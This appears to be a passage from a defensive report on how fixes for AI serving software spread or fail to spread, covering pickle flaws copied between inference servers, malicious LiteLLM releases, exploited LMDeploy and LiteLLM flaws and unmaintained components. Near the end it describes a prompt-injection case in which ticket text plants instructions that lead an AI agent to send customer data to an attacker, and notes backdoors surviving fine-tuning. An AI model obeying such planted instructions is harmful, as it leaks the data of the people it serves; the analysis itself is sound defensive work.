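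The attacker can then steal the model or customers' prompts, or try to reach other machines on the network. The model's safeguards don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't send the model a prompt.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and said that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and Oligo didn't publish a count of vulnerable servers. It demonstrated the attack on two of the six projects, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, but described no case of criminals using it.

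### Which projects copied from which

Oligo first noticed the error in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. Oligo documents copying into two projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", referring to another widely used inference server, and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. This evidence doesn't establish The Hacker News's claim that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others.

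The programmers of vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve may have made the same mistake independently. Oligo doesn't show that vLLM took its code from Meta, or that the other two projects copied theirs from anyone. The standard Python library for ZeroMQ, pyzmq, has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpacks the pickle in one step. According to Oligo, documentation rarely warns of the danger, and coding assistants such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

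If a project has copied a flaw, an investigator can sometimes follow a comment like SGLang's from one project to the next. Independent mistakes have no such comment, so someone has to search each project for the dangerous pattern, which is how Oligo found most of these flaws.

### Six projects and five outcomes

| Project | CVE | Reported | Repaired | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 2024 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
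| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | By May 2025 | Off by default before 6 May 2025; patched version is 0.10.0 | Disabled by default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | By May 2025 | May 2025, in version 0.18.2 | Authenticated the messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None for the 2025 report | By November 2025 | Partly, by November 2025 | Incomplete |
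| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | By November 2025 | No fix found | None |

Oligo gives the month of each repair but not the day it told the maintainers, so the exposure windows can't be calculated.

Meta and Modular made the most thorough repair by replacing pickle with JSON and msgpack. These formats carry data without instructions for rebuilding objects, so the receiving server has nothing to run. NVIDIA kept pickle but added an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects any message with the wrong code. This blocks outsiders who don't have the key, but an attacker who took over a machine holding it could still send a malicious pickle.

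Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but vLLM (2025) said in its advisory of 6 May 2025 it had "decided not to fix this issue" because a repair would be fairly invasive and the affected code, an older engine called V0, had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The newer engine was not vulnerable. The advisory now lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, so an operator on 0.8 or 0.9 was safe from this flaw only if nobody had switched the old engine back on.

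The maintainers had a reasonable case, since the flaw affected only models split across several machines, a setup they didn't expect to be common. The secondary machines also connected out to a primary one, so an attacker had to control the primary machine or redirect traffic inside the network. Oligo called the flaw critical, but its severity score of 8.0 out of 10 is classed as high.

A copy of such code may be more exposed than the original if the new project connects it to the network differently. In 2026, researchers found a similar flaw in an SGLang component that accepted connections on every network address by default. A flaw that a maintainer judges minor in the original may therefore be more serious in a copy.

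Sarathi-Serve is a research framework, so it probably has fewer production users than the others, and its creators have less reason to maintain it.

### SGLang since November 2025

SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but Oligo considered their fixes incomplete. At the time, SGLang listed xAI, NVIDIA, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud among its adopters, although that doesn't show whether any of them used the vulnerable features. CERT/CC has since published four notices that each describe at least one more flaw involving pickle.

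| Notice | Main pickle flaws | Where | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Image and video generation; a module that splits up the encoding work | Version 0.5.10, 5 April 2026 |
| 18 May 2026 | CVE-2026-7301 | The scheduler for image and video generation | None at publication |
| 16 July 2026 | CVE-2026-14890 | A backup system for models split into "experts" | None at publication |
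| 30 July 2026 | CVE-2026-15969 | A function for loading add-on weights | None at publication |

At least one of these was in newly released code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists SGLang versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as vulnerable and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. SGLang released version 0.5.5 on 6 November 2025, the same month that Oligo published its warning about the older ones, and didn't release a corrected version for another 150 days.

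Two teams found that flaw independently. Antiproof reported it to the maintainers on 10 March 2026, according to its *Three RCEs in SGLang*. Orca Security published its findings the next day, saying that the maintainers hadn't responded and no official patch was available. Attackers could read about the flaw for 25 days before a fixed version came out, though operators could block outside access to the affected connections in the meantime. Delaying publication also carried a risk, since two teams had already found the flaw.

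Antiproof reported three other flaws on 10 March. CERT/CC contacted the maintainers about them on 2 April, according to its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). It had received no reply when it published on 18 May, 69 days after Antiproof's report. SGLang was still active in that time and put out five releases, including one test version.

The maintainers have started a more thorough repair. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), they are rewriting the code to use msgpack, as Modular did. In July 2026, however, SGLang's processes were still set to exchange pickles by default, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn that setting off. SGLang operators had to read this advice and change the setting to be protected, whereas vLLM protected its operators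 by default.

One of the flaws in the 30 July notice let attackers bypass an earlier defence. SGLang's SafeUnpickler filter was meant to reject dangerous pickles by checking them against a list of forbidden items. CERT/CC reported that the list was incomplete, so an attacker could write a pickle that ran a command without using any listed item.

SGLang has put out seven releases since that notice, the latest on 30 October 2026. It isn't clear whether any of them fixes the flaws that CERT/CC described in May and July.

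### How often fixes are missing or fail

SafeUnpickler failed for much the same reason as the LlamaIndex patch that Wang and colleagues described. Of the 529 vulnerabilities in their study, 229 (43%) had no fix, and 58 (11%) either had a fix that failed or resulted from a failed fix.

Nearly half of those 58 cases involved path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name containing "../" to reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, checked for this, but attackers could get past the check by writing the dots in the encoded form used in web addresses. The maintainers patched the check, but the new version decoded some names twice, so an attacker who encoded the characters twice could again delete files on the server. Wang and colleagues recommend reducing each path to its standard form and accepting it only if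 it leads to an approved folder.

Twenty-seven of the 529 vulnerabilities involved the same kind of unsafe unpacking as ShadowMQ. One was in PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use to train models. Machines working together on a training run sent each other pickles without sufficient checks, so an attacker could take control of the main machine. The danger of sending pickles between machines was therefore already documented by October 2024, when the study's data end.

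The study's 8% failure rate for fixes is probably a minimum. Wang and colleagues link the failed fixes to later CVEs, so the count could easily miss a weak patch whose failure nobody had yet reported. The 43% without a fix reflects a single point in time and may include flaws that maintainers repaired soon afterwards.

The sample also depends on where people looked for flaws. Before a final check, about two thirds of the researchers' collection came from huntr, a site that pays for reports of vulnerabilities in AI software. Only 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities were in software for serving models or running inference. ShadowMQ and the later SGLang reports suggest that the number was low partly because few people had looked for flaws there.

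### Why a fix in the original doesn't reach the copies

Security scanners compare the packages installed on a machine with the CVE catalogue and warn the operator if a version is vulnerable. The entry for vLLM's flaw names the package "vllm" and its affected versions. If an operator has installed only SGLang, the scanner finds no match for that entry, even though the same faulty code is on the machine.

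SGLang's package page (2026) shows the difference. The project acknowledges that it learned from and reused code from six others, including vLLM, FlashInfer and Outlines. FlashInfer and Outlines are also on SGLang's list of required packages, so a scanner could warn SGLang's users about a flaw in either. vLLM isn't on the list, and what SGLang took from it is recorded only in acknowledgements and comments, which a scanner that checks package names doesn't read.

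Each copy therefore needs its own CVE before such a scanner can find it. SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had none for the flaws that Oligo reported in 2025. Oligo calls these "shadow vulnerabilities", flaws that some people know about but the catalogue doesn't list.

A warning about vLLM would not have given SGLang's maintainers a fix they could reuse. vLLM's fix was to use its new engine, but SGLang had copied code from the old one, so its maintainers would have had to write their own. Meta's change from pickle to JSON was easier to copy, but it had been public for about seven months when NVIDIA and vLLM addressed their own versions of the flaw.

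A fix in pyzmq, the library through which these Python programs use ZeroMQ, would not have repaired all of them. The Hacker News reports that pyzmq's maintainers did address the issue. But the vulnerable code in vLLM received a plain string of bytes and then called pickle itself, so a safer version of pyzmq's `recv_pyobj()` would not have protected it.

Projects can have good reasons to copy code. Oligo points out that these projects compete on speed and often borrow one another's performance improvements. If SGLang had made vLLM a required package just to use one file, its users would have had to install a second inference server, with flaws of its own. Maintainers can still reduce the risk by keeping a list of the files they have copied and following the security notices of the projects they came from. They also need to search their own code for the same pattern, or they may fix the copied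 file but leave the error elsewhere or add it again in a new feature.

### Cursor and Windsurf

The code editors Cursor and Windsurf show that fixes can arrive late even when everyone knows where the code came from. Both have built-in AI assistants and are forks of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, which means each company copied the entire program and now develops its copy separately. VS Code runs on Electron, a toolkit that includes Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron and VS Code before it reaches the two forks.

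OX Security examined the editors after a serious Chromium flaw became public on 11 August 2025. The flaw let malicious code escape Chromium's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, and its finder received $250,000, according to OX Security's *The Aftermath of CVE-2025-4609*. VS Code had an up-to-date version of Chromium, but *The Curse of the Fork*, also by OX Security, found that Cursor and Windsurf were still based on VS Code 1.99.3, four versions behind, and that their copies of Chromium were six major releases behind.

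The delay therefore arose in the last step. To get a newer Chromium in the usual way, each company had to move to a newer VS Code and adapt its own changes to it. The more of the code a company has changed, the more work this takes, and it brings few new features that customers would notice.

In October 2025, OX Security reported that at least 94 known vulnerabilities had become public since the editors' last Chromium update, on 21 March. It estimated that 1.8 million developers were exposed. The count shows how outdated the editors were, but not how many ways there were to break into them, because OX had built a working attack for only one of the 94 and some of the others may affect parts of Chromium that a code editor rarely uses. An old browser engine becomes more dangerous as an editor opens more outside content, and Cursor had recently added a built-in browser.

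Cursor dismissed the report. According to a BleepingComputer article quoted in *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*, a thread on Cursor's own forum, the company told OX that "self-inflicted DoS is out of scope". Cursor was treating the demonstration as a denial of service (DoS) in which users crash their own editor. OX replied that an attacker could use the same flaw to corrupt the program's memory, which can be much more serious than a crash, and that Cursor had ignored the other vulnerabilities. OX has the better argument, because updating Chromium would have fixed all the vulnerabilities, regardless of what the demonstration did. Windsurf doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

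Windsurf seems to have updated first. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) reports that Windsurf's October release notes listed a newer version of Chromium. Cursor released version 2.0 on 29 October, but its release notes didn't list a browser upgrade, and users posted screenshots that still showed older builds. It isn't clear which version of Chromium either editor ships now. Users can check the version in the editor but have to wait for the company to update it.

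## LMDeploy and LiteLLM: servers that customers run themselves

Unlike Cursor's users, a firm that runs an inference server or gateway on its own machines can install a fix as soon as the maintainers release it, but nobody else will install it for the firm. If the firm waits too long, attackers may exploit the flaw first, but installing every new version immediately risks installing one that attackers have tampered with. The inference server LMDeploy illustrates the first risk, and the gateway LiteLLM had both problems in 2026.

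### Twelve and a half hours

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can run models that accept pictures as well as text. A user can attach a picture by giving its web address, and the server fetches it. Until version 0.12.3, LMDeploy didn't check where the address led, so an attacker could give an address inside the operator's private network and use the server to reach machines that the firewall hides from the internet. Many cloud machines can also fetch temporary credentials from an internal address, so a single request could be enough to compromise the operator's cloud account. The Hacker News (2026) credits Igor Stepansky of Orca Security with finding the flaw, CVE-2026-33626.

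GitHub published the advisory in its main database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the security company then set up a honeypot (a decoy server that records attacks) running a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. The first attack came at 03:35 the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, trying to get cloud credentials, looking for databases on the internal network and testing a function that can disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster.

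The interval depends on when it is measured from. LMDeploy posted the advisory in its own repository on 18 April, about 84 hours before the attack. Sysdig doesn't count that posting because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search for. That is reasonable for measuring how fast attackers react to a widely visible warning, but the exposure window had opened by 18 April at the latest, and really when Stepansky found the flaw.

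A honeypot also records only the attacks on itself. Someone may have attacked a real LMDeploy server earlier, and Sysdig had no decoy in place before the main advisory. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the time between that advisory and the first attack that followed it. It is weak evidence about the danger to a typical server, because it rests on one session from one internet address. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in presenting patching alone as too slow, though it did publish the timestamps and the attacker's requests.

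The attack suggests that LMDeploy's operators can't count on attackers ignoring it, even though it is less widely used than servers such as vLLM.

### How much AI tools speed up attacks

No public exploit code existed when the attack on the honeypot began, but the advisory identified the affected file, the input that carried the address, and the missing check. Sysdig argues that a commercial language model can write an exploit when given an advisory this specific as a prompt. It says it has seen working exploits for several other little-used tools appear within hours of their advisories.

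The explanation is plausible, but the LMDeploy attack is weak evidence for it. The exploit puts an internal address where an image's address belongs, and a competent attacker could work that out from the advisory without help. Nothing in the recorded requests shows that the attacker used AI.

Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 jailbreak are better evidence of what the tools can do. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code, but the tests didn't measure how much time an attacker would save. AI probably saves the most time on flaws that are harder to exploit than LMDeploy's, since those might take an attacker without AI days of skilled work.

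Vaguer advisories would help only a little, because LMDeploy is open source and an attacker can compare the fixed version with the previous one to see what changed.

### The LiteLLM release of 24 March

LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is a gateway that lets an application call models from more than 100 providers through one interface. A firm that runs the gateway usually stores in it the keys for all the providers the firm uses, so anyone who controls the gateway can use the firm's accounts with those providers.

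Most users get LiteLLM from PyPI, the public site for Python packages. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. These versions searched the host machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers bypassed the company's release process and uploaded the files straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code.

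How the attackers got the access they needed is less certain. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that attackers had published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build script didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, so it would have accepted a malicious update automatically. But BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, named after the group blamed for the attack, sampled build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version in all of them. The malicious version may have run in a build outside the sample, or the token may have leaked some other way.

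The attackers' programming error helped expose them. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and it launched a second copy of Python, which ran the malware again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. One user, McMahon, traced his computer's freeze to the package and published his findings. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By 16:00 UTC, LiteLLM had worked with PyPI to delete both versions.

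PyPI says the malicious packages were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes in total, whereas LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the site and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would be only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every one had been a malicious version.

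It reached people who let their tools choose the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations did so. Some users may not have known that they had LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it as a dependency. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were safe, as were operators who used its official Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of the program and everything it needs), which was built from pinned versions of its dependencies.

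The number of downloads doesn't show how many victims there were, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. Stolen data gives a better indication. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed 153 gigabytes of it and found links to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). These links suggest that two and a half hours were enough to reach a great many firms, though they don't prove that attackers got into those firms' systems.

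### The signed release of 21 October

LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions until 30 March while it rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company protected later releases by routing them through a private repository, signing its Docker images, and letting only an account tied to one laptop in the office publish.

On 21 October attackers used the GitHub credentials of three LiteLLM engineers to publish a malicious version of the software. One engineer was an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and the attackers used that engineer's credentials to unprotect and change the release code. They used the second engineer's credentials to approve the release and the third's to delete the logs. The altered release process took its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a repository whose name differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" only by a hyphen. LiteLLM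 said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware as version 1.107.0.

The company first suspected that the attackers had got in through a recently patched flaw in its own gateway. After the company investigated, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a master key that somebody had committed to a public repository in May. The key, which had been public for about five months, led to the theft of the three GitHub tokens.

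| | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How attackers published them | Direct upload to PyPI | Through LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Some tags malicious for up to 2 h 33 min |
| Who noticed | A user whose computer froze | Security companies, within six minutes |

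Operators who had switched to the official Docker image after March because it had been safe then were exposed in October if they used a tag such as "latest", which moves to each new release. Customers of the company's private registry were safe both times, as was anyone who stayed on a fixed older version.

TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security companies spotted the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes. It still stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that, so most of the exposure came after outsiders had recognised the malware.

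Removing a package from PyPI doesn't remove it from machines that already have it or disable the keys it stole. Researchers at the security company Wiz told Help Net Security that the attackers began testing stolen AWS keys for access to models on Amazon Bedrock about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems. By then the package had been off PyPI for some time. A firm's exposure to a malicious release ends when it has cleaned the machine and replaced every key the malware could have read, and a gateway holds many keys.

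The malware ran each time Python started. Because pip, the standard tool for listing Python packages, is a Python program, an operator who used it to check which version was installed would have run the malware again.

Reports that place a LiteLLM compromise in November 2026 probably refer to the October one. LiteLLM's incident list includes no third attack, and its only November entry is an update to the October post about a new way of signing releases.

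### Gateways that stayed on old versions

After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified new release. Those versions were free of malware but had ordinary security flaws. The next release, 1.83.0, fixed several of them, including a login bypass that affected operators who had turned on an optional feature, according to LiteLLM. Operators who pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated remained exposed to later attacks that used those flaws.

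CVE-2026-42271, one of the flaws attackers later exploited, became public in April. Two functions for testing connections to outside tools let any user with a valid key, however limited, run commands on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. On 8 June the US agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). That deadline was at least 53 days after disclosure. It isn't known when the attacks started or whom they hit, but attackers were evidently still finding gateways without the fix.

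The flaw also became more dangerous while operators waited. At first an attacker needed a key, so a firm that trusted its staff might reasonably have put off the update. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a second flaw, in the web framework LiteLLM is built on, could let an attacker exploit the first without a key. LiteLLM says the second flaw affected only gateways with a particular configuration. The company fixed its hosted service before publishing the details, but firms running their own gateways had to read the announcement and upgrade.

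Some firms will have missed it because they don't know they run LiteLLM. In ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, a consultant says many organisations use such gateways indirectly, inside other platforms and internal tools. The article covers two further flaws, found by the security company Check Point, that let ordinary users take over a gateway or steal its provider keys. ITPro gives 1.83.9 as the repaired version for both flaws, while LiteLLM says it had fixed one of them in 1.83.0, so 1.83.9 is the safer minimum for operators.

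In August 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described attacks on AI systems exposed to the internet, including LiteLLM gateways. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, report that attackers exploited gateways, collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. Servers that run models often have expensive processors, so an attacker can profit from mining on them without any interest in AI. Installing the patch may not remove an attacker who has already set up a way to return.

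### How many operators patch

Orca Security reports that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts for which a fix exists remain open. Black Kite, another security company, reports that 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200, have unpatched critical flaws. Orca counts alerts and Black Kite counts companies, so neither percentage is the share of AI systems that an attacker could break into.

Orca's figure is a share of alerts. Its software scans customers' cloud accounts and raises an alert for each known flaw it finds, so a single neglected machine can generate hundreds. Suppose a firm has 99 up-to-date servers and one abandoned test server with 300 outdated packages, each with a known flaw. All 300 of its current alerts would be open, although only 1% of its servers are vulnerable. The percentage also depends on whether alerts stay in the count after somebody fixes the flaw. If they are removed,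 nearly all the remaining alerts will be open whatever the firm does.

An attack may fail even when an alert is open, because the flawed code is installed but switched off, as in vLLM's ShadowMQ case, or because the attacker cannot reach the machine.

Black Kite's 34.2% includes any company with at least one critical flaw, even if the flaw isn't in AI software. A start-up with a critical flaw on one forgotten web server therefore counts the same as a firm whose main product is easy to attack. Black Kite assesses companies largely from the outside, which generally means inferring a program's version from what a server reveals. This can overcount flaws, because some operators apply a fix without changing the version number, or miss them, because some vulnerable software can't be detected by an outside scan. The sample consists of AI companies, so it presumably leaves out most of the banks,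 hospitals and other firms that run a gateway like LiteLLM.

Both companies benefit from alarming results. Orca sells the tool that finds the alerts and helps customers prioritize them, and Black Kite sells risk ratings of other firms' suppliers. Their data is still worth considering, since few others could collect it, but these interests may explain why they chose to publish these particular percentages.

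Calculating the share of exploitable systems requires knowing how many copies are running, and how many of those are vulnerable versions, use the affected feature and can be reached by an attacker. Nobody knows how many copies of open-source software are running. The surveys support the weaker claim that many flaws remain unpatched in many places after fixes are released. The attacks that CISA confirmed in June are better evidence that this matters, because attackers gained access to systems.

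PyPI's estimate from March is more informative about updating habits, although it covers only one package. Around half of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest, which helps operators receive fixes but was disastrous that day. Some operators in the other half presumably had no plan for updating.

### Waiting a few hours

The simplest defence against malicious releases is to wait before installing new versions, so that other people have time to find the problem. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installation tool ignore versions published less than, say, three days ago. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were available on PyPI for under three hours, so even a short cooldown would have blocked them.

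But a cooldown also delays fixes. The table below applies several waiting periods to the 2026 cases. The last column assumes that LMDeploy's fixed version came out when the main advisory did and that the operator installed it as soon as the waiting period ended.

| Waiting period | LiteLLM, March and October | LMDeploy fix, relative to first observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Malware installed, if the operator updated while it was available | 12.5 hours before |
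| 6 hours | Avoided | 6.5 hours before |
| 1 day | Avoided | 11.5 hours after |
| 3 days | Avoided | 59.5 hours after |

Six hours looks ideal only in hindsight. The March malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it hadn't crashed people's computers, and the next flaw may attract attackers in less than 12 hours. Few firms could keep to a six-hour schedule at night or over a weekend anyway.

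A better answer is for operators to wait several days before taking new features but to take security fixes at once. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose updates automatically, ignore cooldowns by default when an update fixes a known vulnerability, according to PyPI. An attacker who controls a project could try to exploit this exception by passing off malware as an urgent fix. But neither malicious LiteLLM release was a response to a published vulnerability, so a tool that makes the exception only for published vulnerabilities should have held both back.

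One objection to cooldowns is that if everybody waits, nobody will notice the malware. The March attack partly supports this, since a user discovered the malware by installing it. In October, though, security companies recognised the malicious release within minutes. If such scanning is reliable, most users can wait without slowing detection.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an operator check that a file comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Signatures would probably have helped in March, because the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and so could not have supplied proof that their files came through it. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's system for publishing such proof, which PyPI says lets users detect a release that bypassed the normal process.

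In October the signature was genuine, so an operator who verified the Docker image before installing it would still have installed malware. The build record named the false repository as the source, so checking the source's exact name could have caught the malware. It's unlikely that many operators would have noticed one hyphen by eye.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and has kept no permanent key since 15 November, according to its *Docker Image Security Guide*. Each release now gets a short-lived certificate tied to the company's release workflow, and a public log records every signature. This means there is no longer a permanent key that someone could steal and use elsewhere. The new method would probably not have stopped October's attackers, because they changed the workflow itself, and the certificate only shows that the right workflow ran.

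The October attack also suggests that the demand for quick fixes can weaken security. IT-Administrator reports that earlier that week LiteLLM had temporarily given more people permission to publish so that two engineers could release bug fixes every day. It isn't clear whether the attackers needed these wider permissions. Such reports relied on LiteLLM's first account of the attack, and LiteLLM later said that parts of it were inaccurate.

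### Testing an update before everyone gets it

LiteLLM advises operators to try a new version in a test environment, then change the pinned version and deploy. A large operator can also stage the rollout, updating a few machines first and the rest only if those keep working.

Testing takes time and can't catch everything. In September 2026, version 1.100.0 made one customer's gateways run out of memory repeatedly, with a single process reaching 61 gigabytes. According to LiteLLM, the fault appeared only when a model provider kept failing while a database the gateway relied on was also unreachable. Few test environments would reproduce both at once. In July, two other versions interfered with the reuse of earlier prompts on Amazon Bedrock, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers stayed correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have passed.

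Even without the risk of malware, such faults give operators a good reason not to install every release on the day it appears. A staged rollout would have limited the memory problem to a few machines. It is less effective against malware that steals keys, because running the malware on even one machine may expose them. The test environment therefore needs its own keys, with low spending limits and no access to real data.

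Operators can often protect a server without immediately installing a brand-new version. For LMDeploy operators who couldn't upgrade, Sysdig suggested removing image URLs from incoming requests or switching off image input. It also recommended blocking the server's connections to anything it didn't need. For the exploited LiteLLM flaw, operators could block the two vulnerable functions at the network's edge. None of these measures needs new code from the maintainers, so an operator can block the attack within the hour and then test the real fix properly. Meanwhile, the server lacks a feature for a day or two, and someone has to be available to read the advisory when it comes out.

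LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately first, and to publish them with the advisory only after organisations have had time to upgrade. It argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out an exploit immediately. Recipients would gain the hours or days that LMDeploy's operators didn't have. But everyone else would stay vulnerable without knowing it. An attacker who obtained the private version could also compare it with the public one and find the flaw while most gateways were still unpatched.

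## Components for which no fix is coming

Operators of LMDeploy and LiteLLM could install a fixed version, though some did so too late. Other components will get no fix from upstream, either because the maintainer has stopped work or because the developer can't update the copies already in use. Firms that use these components have to protect themselves.

### AWS Multi Model Server

Multi Model Server is an open-source inference server from AWS that can hold several models and load new ones on request. AWS made its code repository read-only on 20 November 2025. Eleven months later, AWS (2026) disclosed two flaws that affect every released version, so users had no safe version to upgrade to.

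CVE-2026-115812 affects how the server unpacks models. A model arrives as an archive, much like a zip file, which the server unpacks into a models folder. The flaw allows path traversal, as in MLflow, so an attacker's file can land outside that folder and may replace a program that the machine runs later. AWS says this could let an attacker run code with the server's permissions. CVE-2026-115813 is in the code that downloads models. It can make the server send requests to network addresses the operator never intended, much like the LMDeploy flaw.

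OSV's *TorchServe ZipSlip* (2026) gives a similar unpacking flaw in TorchServe, another model server, a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. The score is based on limited tampering and no data theft. It would be too low for a Multi Model Server that accepts archives from strangers, because an attacker who can run code can usually steal data too. A server that loads only its owner's models is in much less danger.

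TorchServe's maintainers fixed their flaw by checking the path of every file before unpacking it. The fix came in version 0.9.0, according to AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The same check would probably work in Multi Model Server, and adding it wouldn't be a large change.

There is still a fair case for AWS's decision not to patch the server. A January 2026 record from Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, lists 103 open issues and dates the last code change to 20 May 2024, 18 months before AWS closed the repository. Anyone who checked could see that the project had ended. AWS then published CVEs for the unmaintained software, which allows security scanners to warn the remaining users. A patch might have encouraged those users to keep using the server, although nobody was maintaining the rest of the code or its dependencies. AWS does fix software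 it still maintains. In September 2026, for example, it released a fixed version of Deep Java Library, its framework for running models from Java programs (AWS, 2026).

The case is weaker for customers who got Multi Model Server through AWS's own instructions. AWS's *Multi-model endpoints*, part of the manual for its model-hosting service SageMaker, tells customers they can build the server into their own containers. In AWS's example, *Amazon SageMaker Multi-Model Endpoints using your own algorithm container*, an AWS toolkit starts the server for them, so a customer who followed it might not recognise the name Multi Model Server in a security notice. AWS owes these customers at least a direct warning and a toolkit that starts a different server. It isn't clear whether they have received either.

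### Anthropic's sample database server

In 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported a SQL injection flaw in a small server that Anthropic had published as sample code. The server let AI models work with an SQLite database through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic had already archived the server and, according to Trend Micro, did not plan to fix it. By then developers had copied it thousands of times.

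In Trend Micro's example, an attacker submits a ticket to a customer-support system. The ticket's text breaks out of the database query and stores hidden instructions. An AI agent later reads the ticket, treats the instructions as legitimate, and sends customer data to the attacker.

Nobody appears to have counted how many owners have repaired their copies. Even if Anthropic had written a fix, each owner would have had to apply it to their own copy. The number of copies also doesn't show how many systems were exposed. The SQLite server shared a repository with Anthropic's other sample servers, so the count includes copies made by developers who wanted a different server, and many copies on GitHub are never run.

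Repairing the original sample code or adding a prominent warning to it would at least have protected the people who copied it afterwards. Anthropic could argue that sample code exists to show how a protocol works and that archiving it was warning enough, but developers copy samples from a protocol's creator because they expect them to be sound.

Parameterised queries would have fixed part of the vulnerability, but only where the programmer writes the command. If the model writes the whole command, the database has to limit what the model can do.

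AWS reached much the same conclusion about its own connector for MySQL, another database. Attackers could get around the connector's read-only mode by placing comments inside a command. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls that mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary. SQLite has no user accounts, so the owner of a copied server would have to open the database file as read-only, or give the server a version of the file without the sensitive tables.

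### Why a better model doesn't replace the old one

The developer of an open-weights model can put a corrected version on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but it can't recall earlier downloads. Deleting the old version would break any product that fetches it at startup.

The flaw may be in the model's file or in its weights. Many older model files use pickle, the format behind ShadowMQ, so code hidden in the file can run as soon as a program loads it. A flaw in the weights affects how the model behaves. For example, it might be vulnerable to a certain jailbreak or contain a backdoor that somebody planted during training.

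Flaws in the weights can pass into fine-tuned copies because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and adjusts them on new examples. Training a model on medical questions may do little to change how it responds to an unrelated trigger phrase, so a backdoor can survive. Compression rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. It is meant to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, so it can preserve faults too.

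Hidden code is easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights. Saving the weights in safetensors, a format that stores the numbers without any code to run, removes the pickle instructions but leaves any backdoor in place. The person who converts the file may also have to load the dangerous version once, which is best done on a machine with no network connection and no keys.

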